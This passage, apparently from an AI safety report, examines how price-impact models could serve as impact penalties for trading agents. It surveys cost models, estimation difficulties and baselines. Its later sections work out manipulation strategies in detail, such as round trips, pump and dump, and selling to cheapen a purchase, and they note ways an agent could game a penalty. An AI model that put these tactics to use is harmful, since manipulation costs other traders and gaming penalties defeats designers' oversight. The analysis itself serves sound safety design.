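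The urgent trader pays $9,600 more on average and cuts the standard deviation of its cost by $66,000. Almgren and Chriss show that, starting from the even schedule, a small shift towards earlier buying always reduces risk much more than it raises expected cost, so only a trader indifferent to risk should buy evenly. They also show that the trader has no reason to revise its plan as the price moves during the day, provided that past movements don't help predict future ones.

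These results depend on rough inputs. Almgren and Chriss set γ from a rule of thumb about when price effects become significant, and they claim "no special insight into the workings of market impact". They also acknowledge an odd consequence of linear impact. Since κ doesn't depend on X, a trader with an order ten times as large would buy it over the same time, multiplying every purchase by ten.

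### Impact that fades

In this model temporary impact has always vanished before the next trade, even if that trade follows a second later. Obizhaeva and Wang replace this assumption with a description of the order book, the list of standing offers to buy or sell. A purchase uses up the cheapest offers, and new ones gradually take their place. If the book holds q shares per dollar of price, buying x shares immediately raises the price by x/q. Part of the rise is permanent and the rest decays at rate ρ:

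impact after time t = x · [K + (1/q − K) · e^(−ρt)]

The cheapest schedule for a trader who ignores risk is then to buy a block of X/(ρT + 2) shares at the start, buy steadily at a rate of ρX/(ρT + 2), and buy another block of the same size as the first at the end. If the book takes 27 minutes to recover halfway, ρ is about 10 per trading day, and the fund would buy 33,300 shares at the open, 333,300 during the day and 33,300 at the close.

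The opening block pushes the price above its resting level, which attracts new sellers. The steady purchases then take their offers as fast as they arrive. The closing block can be large because there are no later purchases for it to make more expensive. If half of each purchase's immediate impact is permanent, this schedule lowers the fund's fading-impact cost from $7,200 to $6,700, or by 7.4%, which matches the saving Obizhaeva and Wang report for this speed of recovery. Permanent impact still costs $40,000, so the total falls by only about 1%.

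Propagator models generalise this to any pattern of fading. In the basic version, the price at time t is

mₜ = m₀ + Σ G(t − s) · εₛ + noise

where the sum covers all trades before t, εₛ is +1 if the trade at time s was a purchase and −1 if it was a sale, and G, the propagator, gives the impact that remains after a given time. If G is constant, impact is permanent. If it falls straight to zero, impact is temporary, and if it falls exponentially, the result resembles Obizhaeva and Wang's model.

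Physicists have often favoured a slower decline because trades are correlated. Large investors split their orders, so purchases tend to follow purchases for a long time. If every purchase raised the price permanently by the same amount, these runs would make prices predictable. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) notes that prices could then follow a random walk only if trades were uncorrelated. With correlated trades, prices can still follow a random walk if impact fades at a rate that exactly offsets the correlation. When the correlation between trades falls with elapsed time τ in proportion to τ^(−g), impact has to fall in proportion to τ^(−(1−g)/2). With g at 0.5, impact halves each time the elapsed time grows sixteenfold. It is less clear whether real impact fades like this. *Is price-impact decay statistically identifiable by propagator estimation?* (Fujiwara, Sato and Kanazawa,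 2026) proves that the standard estimation method finds such a decline even when the true impact is permanent.

Fading impact is compatible with Kyle's explanation. *A Stationary Kyle Setup* (Vodret, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2020) derives a propagator model from a version of Kyle's market with no final date on which everyone learns the share's value. In this version, price impact has an almost permanent component, which comes from slow changes in value, and another that fades faster.

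### The square-root formula

All of the formulas above make impact proportional to order size. The square-root law instead puts the average impact of a metaorder at

I = Y · σ · √(Q/V)

where Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's average daily volume, σ is its daily volatility as a fraction of the price, and Y is a constant. Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, give a typical range of 0.5 to 1.0 for Y. For the fund's order, this means a rise of between 10 and 20 cents.

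A linear model that matches the square-root law for the fund's order predicts a much smaller impact for small orders. With Y at 1, an order for 4,000 shares, a hundredth of the size, moves the price by 2 cents under the square-root law and by 0.2 cents under the linear model. If impact grows with the square root of the number of shares bought so far, the fund also pays an average of two thirds of the final price rise in extra cost per share, instead of half. For a 20-cent impact, its total extra cost is then about $53,000 instead of $40,000. The square-root formula does not include the time the order takes, so a trader can't use it to schedule purchases.

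Hey, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2023), in *Trading with Concave Price Impact and Impact Decay*, combine the square root with fading. They keep a running total J of the trader's purchases, in which older purchases count for less, and set impact equal to h(J). The function h is close to a straight line for small totals and can bend towards a square root for large ones. This leads to a simple rule for a trader who expects the price to rise by a steady amount α for reasons unrelated to its own trading. The trader should buy until its own impact reaches

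I = α / (1 + b)

where b is the exponent of the impact function. With linear impact, b is 1 and the trader gives up half of the expected gain to impact, just as Kyle's insider does. With a square root, b is ½ and the share is two thirds. A trader who expects a rise of 0.6% should accept 0.4% of impact.

### Execution cost as a kind of impact penalty

The insider buys a million shares and not two million because further buying would cost too much. The patient trader spreads its order over the day for the same reason. An agent under an impact penalty holds back in much the same way, and the algebra is similar too. Leaving out spreads and fees, a buyer's expected execution cost is

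cost = Σ nₖ · Iₖ

where Iₖ is the gap between the price it pays in interval k and the unaffected price. Like an impact penalty, this is a deviation from a baseline multiplied by a weight. But no designer chooses the weight. It is nₖ, the number of shares the trader happens to be buying at that moment.

Execution-cost models give price impact no weight once the trader stops buying. In the Almgren–Chriss example, both the patient and the urgent trader leave the price 20 cents higher, and neither loses anything from the rise after completing its order. For an order of fixed size, minimising execution cost reduces temporary impact but does not change permanent impact. It may even lead the trader to move the price deliberately when doing so makes later purchases cheaper, as with the opening block in Obizhaeva and Wang's schedule.

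Execution cost also leaves out the effect on almost everyone else who trades that day. Suppose the fund buys 400,000 of the ten million shares traded that day, trading is even throughout the day, and the fund's impact averages 10 cents a share. Sellers then receive $1 million more than they would have without the fund, of which the fund pays $40,000 and the other buyers pay $960,000. The fund's objective therefore includes 4% of what its impact costs buyers, the same as its share of the day's volume. This percentage would be close to zero for a small trader and would reach 100% only for a trader that did all of the buying. An impact penalty can make up some of the difference, but the $200,000 penalty from the earlier example is still far less than the other buyers pay.

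The trader's objective also doesn't depend on how far the price ends up from the share's value. The fund pushes the price away from the best available estimate of value and Kyle's insider pushes it closer to the true value, but both pay for the impact they cause. An ordinary impact penalty also ignores whether the price moves toward or away from value. Suppose a designer imposes the same rate, $1 million per dollar of price movement, on the insider who knows the share is worth $51, and the market makers keep the same pricing rule. The insider's best order falls from a million shares to 500,000, and trading profit before the penalty falls from $500,000 to $375,000. The average price rises to $50.25 instead of $50.50, so the penalty halves the impact but leaves the price further from the true value. A penalty that applied only to movements away from value would avoid this, but the designer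 would have to know the value, and in Kyle's model only the insider does.

### Cost models in training environments

Developers now use these formulas to train trading agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A simulated market needs a rule for how the agent's orders change the price it pays. The environments that Abbade and Costa released in 2026 let users choose between the Almgren–Chriss, square-root and Obizhaeva–Wang models and a flat fee of 0.1% of the value of each trade. For the fund's $20 million order, the flat fee would be $20,000 whether the agent bought everything in a second or over a whole day, so an agent trained with it has no incentive to trade slowly.

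Abbade and Costa trained five learning algorithms on the stocks of the NASDAQ 100 index, once with the flat fee and once with the Almgren–Chriss model. The clearest change was in the algorithm TD3 with its default settings. With the flat fee, it traded 19% of its portfolio a day at a cost of about $200,000. With the Almgren–Chriss model, it traded 1% a day at a cost of $8,000, and its total return in the test period fell only from 22% to 18%. Part of the fall in cost could come from the different formula, but the fall in trading is a real change in behaviour. The effect on returns was inconsistent. After tuning, TD3 earned more with the Almgren–Chriss model than with the flat fee (30% against 24%), while another algorithm, PPO, earned less (25% against 34%). Abbade and Costa have not yet systematically tested the Obizhaeva–Wang setting.

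de Witt and Pakkanen (2026), in *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*, built a propagator model into an environment for agents that, like the fund's, have a fixed order to complete. In this model, the impact of each minute's purchases grows roughly with the square root of their share of market volume and then decays exponentially. The agent's goal is to minimise its own implementation shortfall. On 4,900 simulated orders worth $21 billion, the best agent paid an average of 0.021% above the initial price. A standard schedule that follows the market's volume through the day paid 0.052%. The difference comes to about $6.5 million, all of it the agent's own savings. The calculation leaves out other traders' gains and losses.

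Some training environments omit price impact. The trading task in *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, replays historical prices that the agent's orders do not affect, so an agent trained there cannot learn to limit its impact or to exploit it. By contrast, the simulated order book in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* includes both the direct impact of using up offers and the indirect impact of other participants' reactions.

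A fixed formula also leaves out learning by the rest of the market. In Kyle's model, K depends on what market makers believe about the people they trade with, so it should change if those people change their behaviour. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, therefore trained market makers alongside an insider and a trader with an order to complete. Schedules optimised against a fixed impact formula performed poorly once the market makers could adapt, because they learned to exploit predictable buying. In such a market, the impact of the fund's 400,000 shares would depend partly on how easily others could predict its schedule.

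## Can an agent's effect on prices be measured?

Every cost model contains constants that analysts must estimate from trading records, such as the Y in the square-root law. The impact of metaorders is very regular when averaged over thousands of orders, but the impact of a single order is almost undetectable. Researchers disagree about whether an average from past trading would hold for an agent that trades in a new way.

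### Estimates from trading records

Almgren, Thum, Hauptmann and Li published an early direct estimate of price impact in 2005, in a working paper from Citigroup's research group. The average order in their data lasted 0.39 of a trading day. Tsaknaki and colleagues, who reuse the method, explain that it requires measuring how far the price moved from the start to the end of each metaorder and how much the trader paid on average above the starting price. If the trader bought at an even pace, the average extra payment includes half of the price movement, and the rest is temporary impact. In the Almgren–Chriss example, the price rises by 20 cents and the patient trader pays an average of 15 cents extra, so temporary impact is 15 − 10 = 5 cents. The analyst then fits both the price movement and the temporary impact to order size across the whole sample.

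Studies of this kind usually relied on the orders of a single institution, which were few and not a random sample. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, instead had every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019, with codes for the servers that sent them. The codes let them follow individual trading desks. Exchange records don't show what anyone decided, so they inferred the metaorders: if a desk's successive market orders (orders that trade immediately) were all purchases or all sales, they counted them as one metaorder. They then fitted the formula

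impact ÷ daily volatility = c · (order size ÷ daily volume)^δ

to each liquid stock, meaning one with more than 100,000 metaorders. They counted a stock as new after the exchange upgraded its system in 2015, which gave them 2,299 cases. The exponent δ averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071 across stocks.

To test whether the exponent differs between stocks, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices in which it was exactly 0.5 for every stock. Their method again gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. This means that the method slightly underestimates the exponent, that the corrected average is 0.500, and that sampling error explains nearly all of the variation. Any real differences between stocks would have a standard deviation of only about 0.035. For 1,293 active traders, the average exponent was 0.493, and again most of the variation was sampling error. The data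 showed no relation between a stock's exponent and its distribution of order sizes, contrary to the predictions of two well-known theories. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) reports the same law for a large US company.

A penalty also depends on c, which is much less regular. It averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders. For the pension fund's order of 4% of daily volume, these averages give impacts of 17 cents and 30 cents. Sato and Kanazawa leave open what makes c larger or smaller.

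Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2026) used Tokyo data to trace the square-root law to individual orders. They call it a "double" square-root law because each small order's impact grows with the square root of its size, then fades with the inverse square root of time. Together, these effects can produce the law for whole metaorders. If time is measured by how many orders the trader has placed since, n orders of size q have a combined impact proportional to √q · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n). This is roughly 2√(nq), or twice the square root of the total size.

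Average impact also hardly depends on speed. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two metaorders of the same size, one executed at 0.1% of market volume and the other at 1%. A propagator model that reproduces the square-root shape predicts that the faster order will have 3.2 times the impact. They write that the two have essentially the same impact in the data. Buying the same number of shares more slowly would therefore do little to reduce an agent's average impact.

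*Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact* (Hey, Neuman and Tuschmann, 2025) estimates how impact fades without assuming a formula for the decay. Its method treats the impact remaining after each time step as a separate unknown and finds the values that best fit observed prices. The researchers applied it to ten years of corn futures trades by the investment firm Capital Fund Management (CFM). Institutions often place only one metaorder per asset per day, and even long histories rarely contain more than 1,000 for any asset, so they added artificial metaorders assembled from market-wide trading records. Replacing linear impact with square-root impact doubled the share of price variation that the model explained, to nearly 5%. Such a low figure is reasonable, because an order whose impact is a fifth of the size of other price movements, like the pension fund's, accounts for only about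 4% of the variance.

The share rose to between 6.3% and 6.5% when Hey and colleagues included the firm's trades in corn futures with other expiry dates. Trades in one asset can move the price of another (cross-impact), and the more heavily traded contracts affected the others more than the others affected them. A penalty that covers only the price of the contract an agent trades would miss these effects.

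Estimates of how much impact lasts differ widely. *Diffusive Market Impact* (Bonart, 2026) notes that many studies find about two thirds of the peak remaining the next day or permanently, while one that separated the effects of successive metaorders found 42%. Bouchaud and colleagues put the lasting part close to zero for trades that carry no information. If the pension fund's impact peaks at 20 cents, these figures imply a lasting impact of 13 cents, 8 cents or almost nothing. Some of the disagreement may come from the estimation methods. Fujiwara and colleagues proved that the standard method can show a decline even when the true impact is permanent.

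### How many orders does an estimate need?

Suppose a stock's volatility is 2% a day, or 200 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and an order makes up 1% of daily volume. If the constant Y is 1, the square-root law gives an impact of 2% × √0.01, or 20 basis points. Unrelated news typically moves the price ten times as far on the same day. The average impact measured over N orders has a standard error, or typical error, of 200/√N basis points. Measuring the impact to within a tenth, or 2 basis points, therefore takes 10,000 orders.

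The same calculation for other cases gives the following numbers, in basis points.

| What the analyst measures | Impact | Noise | Orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 1% of daily volume, over a day | 20 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Order of 4% of daily volume, over a day | 40 | 200 | 2,500 |
| Order of 4% of daily volume, over a quarter of a day | 40 | 100 | 625 |
| What is left of the 4% order's impact after 25 days, if 40% remains | 16 | 1,000 | 390,625 |

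A fund that placed one order of 4% every trading day would need about ten years to collect 2,500 of them. The impact of faster orders is easier to measure, because noise grows with the square root of time, while impact hardly depends on how long the order takes. Lasting impact is by far the hardest part of a price change to measure, and it is the part that matters to a designer who cares about permanent changes to the environment.

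These numbers concern averages. If the price rises by 60 cents on the day the pension fund buys, the best estimate of the fund's own impact from that day alone is 60 cents, with a 95% margin of error of nearly $2 either way, so the true figure could be 20 cents, 50 cents or zero. Data from other days would show what such orders do on average, but not what this one did, because other traders may have reacted more or less strongly than usual.

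The shape of the impact function is harder to estimate than its average level. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested this in a simulated market in which they knew that permanent impact grew with the rate of trading to the power of 0.1. They applied the 2005 method to simulated samples of 500 and 5,000 evenly paced orders. They based the highest of their three volatility levels on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. Their estimates of the exponent were as follows, with standard errors in brackets.

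| Volatility in the simulation | 500 orders | 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.99 (1.88) | 0.26 (0.61) |
| 0.0030 | 0.79 (0.94) | 0.48 (0.22) |
| 0.0020 | 0.20 (0.31) | 0.15 (0.10) |

With 500 orders and the highest volatility, an analyst would have concluded that impact was almost exactly proportional to the rate of trading, when it barely depended on the rate. The standard error was larger than the entire range of exponents the method considers, from 0 to 1.

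The top row probably exaggerates the difficulty. Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated the volatility for a whole order but applied it at each of the order's 21 steps, which makes the total noise √21, or 4.6, times as large. The noise in the middle row is closer to the level they calculated. Their orders also differed in size by no more than a factor of 20, and with an exponent of 0.1 the largest order has only 1.35 times the impact of the smallest. Real exponents are nearer 0.5, and the EuroStoxx study described earlier covered a far wider range of sizes. Even in the middle row, 500 orders left the exponent almost unknown, and few institutions have many more than that for a single asset.

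### What the safety baselines mean for prices

The starting-state baseline corresponds to the arrival price, which is the market price when the agent receives its order. Anyone can observe it, and traders already use it to calculate implementation shortfall. But the difference between the arrival price and the closing price is mostly due to news. Suppose the pension fund's agent loses $1 million for each dollar of difference in either direction, and the stock's volatility is $1 a day. The agent then loses an average of $798,000 a day without trading at all. If it raises the price by 20 cents, it loses an average of $814,000, which is only $16,000 more, instead of the $200,000 the designer intended. The increase is small because on nearly half of all days the price would have fallen without the agent, and its buying moves the price back towards the arrival price.

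With the inaction baseline, the designer compares the market price with the unaffected price. In a simulation, this is easy: the designer runs the market twice with the same random shocks, once with the agent and once without it. In a real market, the designer has to estimate the unaffected price by subtracting the impact that a model predicts from the price that occurred:

penalised change = observed price − (observed price − predicted impact) = predicted impact

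The observed price cancels out, so the agent loses reward for the impact the model predicts, whatever it did to the actual price. This removes the noise, and it may work well if the model is right on average for the agent's trades. But it also gives the agent a reason to look for trades whose impact the model underestimates.

The stepwise inaction baseline corresponds to the price that would follow if the agent stopped trading now. Before each small order, the designer compares the prices expected after it with the prices expected if the agent cancelled the rest of the metaorder. Both forecasts contain the effects of earlier purchases, including any part that has yet to fade. Under the square-root law, the difference between them depends heavily on how much the agent has already bought. The first 4,000 of the fund's 400,000 shares raise the price by 2 cents, and the last 4,000 raise it by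 0.1 cents. The same small order therefore carries twenty times the penalty at the start of a metaorder as at the end, so the designer needs a rule for when one metaorder ends and the next begins. Without a good rule, an agent could reduce its penalty by presenting a new purchase as the continuation of an old one.

### Separating cause from correlation

Averaging over many orders removes noise but not the bias that comes from traders' forecasts. Suppose an agent buys only when it forecasts a price rise, and the price would have risen by an average of 10 cents a share without its orders. If its true impact is 20 cents, the price rises by an average of 30 cents. An analyst who averaged 10,000 orders would get a very precise estimate of 30 cents, which is 50% more than the true impact.

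The bias can also make impact look smaller than it is. A buyer who posts a bid and waits for someone to accept it tends to buy when the price is falling. Market conditions can bias the estimate too, because traders place larger orders when they expect the market to absorb them easily. Bonart says practitioners know this problem well but still commonly control for the trader's forecasts and treat the rest of the price change as the effect of the trades. Any price change predicted by a forecast the analyst doesn't know about then counts as impact.

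The artificial metaorders from the EuroStoxx study followed the square-root law although no single trader had planned them, which suggests that individual traders' forecasts do not produce the law's shape. But these metaorders can't show how much of the price change the trades caused. All the trades really took place, and regrouping them does not show what the price would have been without some of them.

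Random trading can reveal an agent's effect on prices. If a computer tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, its orders cannot be related to news or forecasts, so any average price movement in the direction of the orders is the effect of trading. But to measure its impact to within a tenth, the pension fund would need about 2,500 random orders of 400,000 shares, which would cost $100 million at an execution cost of $40,000 each. A cheaper design uses orders the fund wants to place anyway and tosses a coin to decide whether each one goes out today or tomorrow. The analyst then compares the two groups' price changes on the day of the toss. Because this measures the difference between two noisy averages, it needs four times as many orders, or about 10,000.

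Causal regularisation makes a small experiment more informative. The analyst fits an impact model to the plentiful ordinary orders while shrinking its coefficients towards zero to offset the bias. To choose how strongly to shrink them, the analyst tries several strengths and keeps the one that best predicts the effects of a small set of randomised orders. The analyst therefore uses the scarce random data only to set that one number, and estimates the rest of the model from the ordinary data. This works best if the bias mainly makes the coefficients too large. Shrinking them would not help with the buyer who waits for falling prices, whose estimated impact is already too small.

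An agent can also learn its impact as it trades. Park and Van Roy (2012), in *Adaptive Execution*, study a trader who starts without knowing how strongly its orders move the price. The trader could simply update its estimate after each trade and act as if it were correct. But if early bad luck makes the estimate too high, the trader trades less, collects less information and may take a long time to correct the error. Park and Van Roy's algorithm pulls the estimates towards zero, which encourages trading, and changes them only once it has enough evidence. In simulations it earned more than the simple approach. They conclude that a trader can benefit from placing extra orders just to learn about price impact. They assume that the trader already knows how other observable factors predict returns, so their trader doesn't face the causal problem.

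An impact penalty discourages an agent from making the trades that would show whether the penalty is accurate. If the agent halves the size of its orders in response, its impact falls by a factor of about 1.4 under the square-root law, so it needs twice as many orders to estimate that impact equally precisely. If it stops trading because its estimate is too high, it will never find out that the estimate was wrong.

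### Does an estimate survive a change in the agent's behaviour?

Even a perfect experiment measures the market's response to the way somebody traded during the experiment. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, argues that this response depends on the trader's own habits. The argument starts from the fact that past returns are almost useless for predicting future ones in liquid markets, because traders exploit any pattern until it disappears. Bonart assumes that this would also be true if one particular trader had never taken part. The returns in the two worlds are related by

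actual return = return without the trader + trader's impact

Suppose the trader's orders are unrelated to the returns that would have occurred anyway, and returns are unpredictable both with and without those orders. Then the price changes the trader causes must also be uncorrelated from one period to the next.

If a fund always spread its purchases over five days and the market responded to every purchase in the same way, the price would climb each day, and anyone who noticed the rise on Monday could expect more to follow. Other traders would buy on Monday and sell to the fund later in the week. Their trades would make the price rise earlier, until the pattern disappeared. Bonart counts both the fund's direct effect and these reactions as part of the fund's impact. A fund that bought one day and sold the next would provoke different reactions, so its impact would follow a different law.

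The theory also yields the square-root law. If each trade changes the price by a typical amount s, and these changes are uncorrelated, the typical total change after n trades is s√n. Bonart treats a metaorder as a typical price swing of this kind, so its impact grows with the square root of the number of trades. For traders with strong short-term information, the theory predicts that impact is closer to proportional to the number of trades.

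If Bonart is right, a designer can't estimate impact from past trades, train an agent against that estimate and expect the estimate to hold after deployment. Bonart writes that the old impact law "may become useless" after a fundamental change in trading style or in the amount of capital. Cheridito and colleagues saw something similar in simulation, when market makers learned to exploit predictable schedules. The designer would have to wait for the market to adapt and then estimate impact again, which could take thousands of orders, and each large change to the agent's policy would restart the process. The combined impact of several agents might also differ from the sum of their individual impacts, since Bonart's theory allows it to depend on the order in which they entered the market.

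The theory applies to persistent trading patterns. Bonart explicitly excludes one-off interventions, so the theory makes no prediction about an agent that places a single unusual order. It requires markets to adapt in much less time than the period an analyst studies, but that period is typically years, so adaptation need not be quick.

The choice of baseline raises a further complication in Kyle's model, where market makers set prices according to whom they expect to trade with. Bonart points out that a trader in this model can have an "impact" without trading. In the numerical example from the previous section, noise traders who buy a million shares raise the price by 50 cents because the market makers suspect an insider. If everyone knew that the insider had left the market for good, orders would carry no information and the same purchase would not move the price. An insider who stays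 in the market but places no order today therefore has an impact of 50 cents compared with a world without the insider, but no impact compared with a world in which the insider merely does nothing today. Armstrong and Levinstein use the first kind of baseline, a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. Under that baseline, an agent could be penalised for other people's expectations about it, and it could not avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

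Bouchaud and colleagues take the rival view that prices respond mechanically to volume, in much the same way whoever is trading. Most trading is anonymous, and they doubt that other traders can tell which orders belong together. Under the square-root law, the effect of the next order depends on how many the trader has already placed, so other traders could adapt to this only if they knew when each metaorder began. Bouchaud and colleagues calculate how many market trades it takes for a metaorder to stand out from the usual correlations in order flow. A trader responsible for 10% of trades might stand out after about 100 market trades if those correlations are weak, while one responsible for 1% might need a million if they are stronger, which is 50 days of trading in a stock with 20,000 trades a day. They concede that methods using order sizes and timing could do better.

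They also describe a propagator model that meets most of Bonart's conditions without producing the square-root law. In this model, impact fades just fast enough to keep returns unpredictable. The impact of a single extra metaorder is proportional to its size to the power of about 0.75, and it also depends on how fast the metaorder is executed. Unpredictable prices are therefore not enough to explain the law. *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox*, by Sato, Fujiwara and Kanazawa, instead builds square-root impact into a model of this type to explain how prices can resemble a random walk when order flow is predictable.

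The alternative explanation that Bouchaud and colleagues prefer relies on volume. Suppose that a day's trading consists of M equal metaorders in random directions, each with an impact of Yσ(1/M)^δ. Their combined contribution to the variance of the day's price change is

M · Y²σ² · (1/M)^(2δ) = Y²σ² · M^(1−2δ)

If metaorders contribute a fixed share of the total variance σ² however many there are, and Y is the same in every market, then δ must be one half. If δ were 1, Y would have to be ten times as large in a market with 10,000 metaorders a day as in one with 100. This account doesn't require anyone to identify who is trading, so the same formula should apply to a new agent. Bouchaud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain why the share should be fixed.

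Bonart replies that no one needs to recognise the trader. In a model with many arbitrageurs, each removes the patterns it can predict from past prices and its own private information. Together, they make the trader's impact unpredictable. The proof requires that the arbitrageurs collectively know everything else that moves the price, which Bonart calls "a substantial assumption". It also assumes that the market settles into a steady state.

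The Tokyo results fit both views, because different traders can have different impact laws that all produce square-root impact for their typical metaorders. There is little direct evidence. According to Bonart, only one study, by Tóth, Eisler and Bouchaud, has compared the response to one asset manager's trades with the response to everyone else's. It found no significant difference, but Bonart's theory also predicts little difference in this case, because the manager's trading pattern was close to that of the rest of the market. An earlier study by Bladon, Moro and Galla found that impact does vary between participants.

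Bouchaud and colleagues propose studying isolated metaorders, which a trader places long after their previous one. If the law depends on a steady stream of trades, isolated metaorders should not obey it. They seem to obey it in CFM's data, though the three researchers, who all work at CFM, are rechecking this. Even if the result holds up, it would not be decisive, because other market participants might recognise a trader who returns after a long gap.

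A better test would compare traders whose patterns really differ, which Bonart says nobody has yet done. The most direct way would be an experiment in which a large fund randomly assigns its stocks to two groups and trades them in different patterns long enough for the market to adapt. For example, it could spread purchases over five days in one group and complete them in one day in the other. It would then place identical orders in both groups, choosing at random whether to buy or sell, and compare the price changes. If impact averages 20 cents and daily volatility is $1, detecting a difference of 4 cents at two standard errors takes 5,000 orders in each group. With one order per stock per day, that is 100 days of trading in 100 stocks. Equal impacts would favour a universal response, and a designer could then use estimates from other people's trades to penalise a new agent. A clear difference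 would mean that the designer has to measure each new policy's impact after the market has adapted to it.

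## When does limiting impact remove the incentive to manipulate?

Suppose a designer can estimate an agent's price impact well and limits it. Whether the limit stops manipulation depends on where the profit comes from. The agent may profit from its trades alone, by buying and selling in a pattern that brings in more cash than it costs. Or its reward may include a separate holding whose value depends on the price, such as the pension fund's two million shares valued at the close. The right limits can prevent the first kind of profit, but they work badly when the outside holding is large.

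### When a round trip pays

*Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) proves that if price impact is permanent and does not change over time, only linear impact rules out dynamic arbitrage, a round trip that makes money on average only through the agent's own impact. With linear impact, the agent's effect on the price depends only on how much it holds. If each million shares adds 50 cents, the price is 50 cents higher whenever the agent holds a million shares, however fast it bought them. The agent therefore sells each share at the price it paid, and loses whatever it spent on temporary impact. Temporary impact does not have to be linear, because it only adds to the cost.

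If permanent impact is not linear, buying the same million shares can raise the price by different amounts depending on how the agent buys them, and the agent can exploit the difference. By repeating such trades, it could in theory earn an unlimited expected profit with almost no risk relative to that profit. Huberman and Stanzl call this quasi-arbitrage and treat it as a sign that a model cannot describe a working market.

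Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, extended the analysis to impact that fades, using a propagator model in which immediate impact depends on the speed of trading:

price = starting price + Σ f(vₛ) · G(t − s) + noise

Here f(vₛ) is the immediate impact of trading at rate vₛ at time s. If impact fades exponentially, f must again be linear to rule out manipulation. *Price manipulation in models of the order book* (Gatheral, 2009) gives an example in which a trader profits from a round trip because f is a square root. The trader buys at a rate of 0.2 for five sixths of the period and sells at a rate of 1 for the last sixth, while impact decays by a factor of e over the period. In the model's units, the impact of the buying costs 0.0240 and the impact of the selling costs another 0.0131. But the purchases have raised the price at which the trader sells, which brings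 in 0.0388, so the round trip earns 0.0017. The trader buys slowly because, with a square root, small orders move the price more per share than large ones.

If impact fades more gradually, in proportion to 1/τ^γ after a time τ, and immediate impact grows with the trading rate to the power δ, Gatheral derives two conditions for ruling out manipulation:

γ + δ ≥ 1 and γ ≥ 2 − log 3 / log 2 ≈ 0.415

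The first condition means that the more sharply impact flattens for large orders, the faster it must fade. With square-root impact, γ must be at least 0.5, so impact must at least halve each time the elapsed time quadruples. The second condition comes from very fast trading. An order book holds a limited number of offers, and the price rises without limit as a buyer approaches the end of the book. A trader could buy almost fast enough to exhaust the book and then sell more slowly, which Gatheral calls pump and dump. Gatheral cites estimates of about 0.6 for δ and 0.4 for γ, which add up to 1. Real markets therefore seem to be close to the boundary, and small errors in the estimates could change which side they appear to be on.

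### Selling in order to buy

Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014), in *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, found that a model can meet both conditions and still allow manipulation. They ran a computer search for the cheapest way to buy 10% of the market's volume over 100 intervals, with δ at 0.55 and γ at 0.45. Buying evenly cost 0.0331 in the model's units. The best schedule it found had an expected cost of −0.0029, so the trader would on average be paid to buy. This schedule alternated a few short bursts of buying with long periods of slow selling. Because all impact in this model eventually fades, the trader could then wait, sell the shares using the schedule's mirror image, and profit again.

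Even when the total cost stays positive, an agent may buy more cheaply by selling along the way. Alfonsi, Schied and Slynko named this transaction-triggered price manipulation. It matters for safety because even an agent with an honest task and no outside holdings has an incentive to manipulate the price. In the simplest version of the model, with two equal periods and both exponents at 0.5, the formula of Curato and colleagues implies that the pension fund's agent should sell about 26,000 shares in the first period and buy 426,000 in the second. Selling first pushes the price down and makes the order about 11% cheaper than buying evenly.

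A designer can stop this by forbidding the agent to sell while it carries out a purchase. In the example where the best schedule cost −0.0029, this rule raised the cost to 0.0212, still about a third less than the cost of buying evenly. The rule works because buying honestly never requires a sale. If an agent has good reasons to both buy and sell, the designer needs a limit that allows honest round trips but makes manipulative ones unprofitable.

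### A round trip at two speeds

Tsaknaki and colleagues give a formula simple enough to test such limits. Their trader buys α units in each of the first n steps, then sells everything evenly over the remaining T − n steps. Each trade of v units moves the price permanently by θv^δ, and the trader pays a temporary cost of κv per unit on top. The expected cash at the end is

cash = A · α^(1+δ) − B · α²

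A = (nθ/2) · [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) · (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κnT/(T − n)

The first term is what the trader gains by moving the price, and the second is its temporary impact cost. Tsaknaki and colleagues set T to 21, δ to 0.1, θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003. With n at 17, A is 0.01235 and B is 0.02678. The best α is then 0.218, and the expected profit is 0.00104. (Buying for 18 steps instead of 17 would earn 0.2% more.)

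With δ at 0.1, an order's size hardly affects how far it moves the price. The 17 small purchases raise the price by a total of 0.00146, and the four sales, each more than four times as large as a purchase, lower it by only 0.00040. The trader pays an average of 0.00075 above the starting price and sells at an average of 0.00103 above it, earning the difference on 3.7 units.

If impact is linear, δ is 1 and the formula reduces to

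cash = α² · nT/(T − n) · (θ/2 − κ)

This is a loss whenever κ exceeds θ/2, whatever α and n are. Here κ is six times θ/2, so the trader does best not to trade. The θ/2 appears because the model works in steps, and each order executes before its permanent impact reaches the price.

The profit at δ = 0.1 is only an average. At the middle of Tsaknaki and colleagues' three volatility levels, the cash from one round trip has a standard deviation of about 0.03, nearly 30 times the expected profit. A trader would need many repetitions to notice that the strategy works, but noise alone gives a reward-maximising agent no reason to avoid it.

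### Four limits on the same trade

Tsaknaki and colleagues do not limit their trader. The following figures extend their formula to four limits, keeping n at 17. The last column repeats the calculation with δ at 0.5.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best profit without a limit | 0.00104 | 0.000056 |
| Best profit if the holding is capped at half its preferred size | 0.00076 | 0.000037 |
| Best profit if κ is ten times higher | 0.000062 | 0.00000006 |
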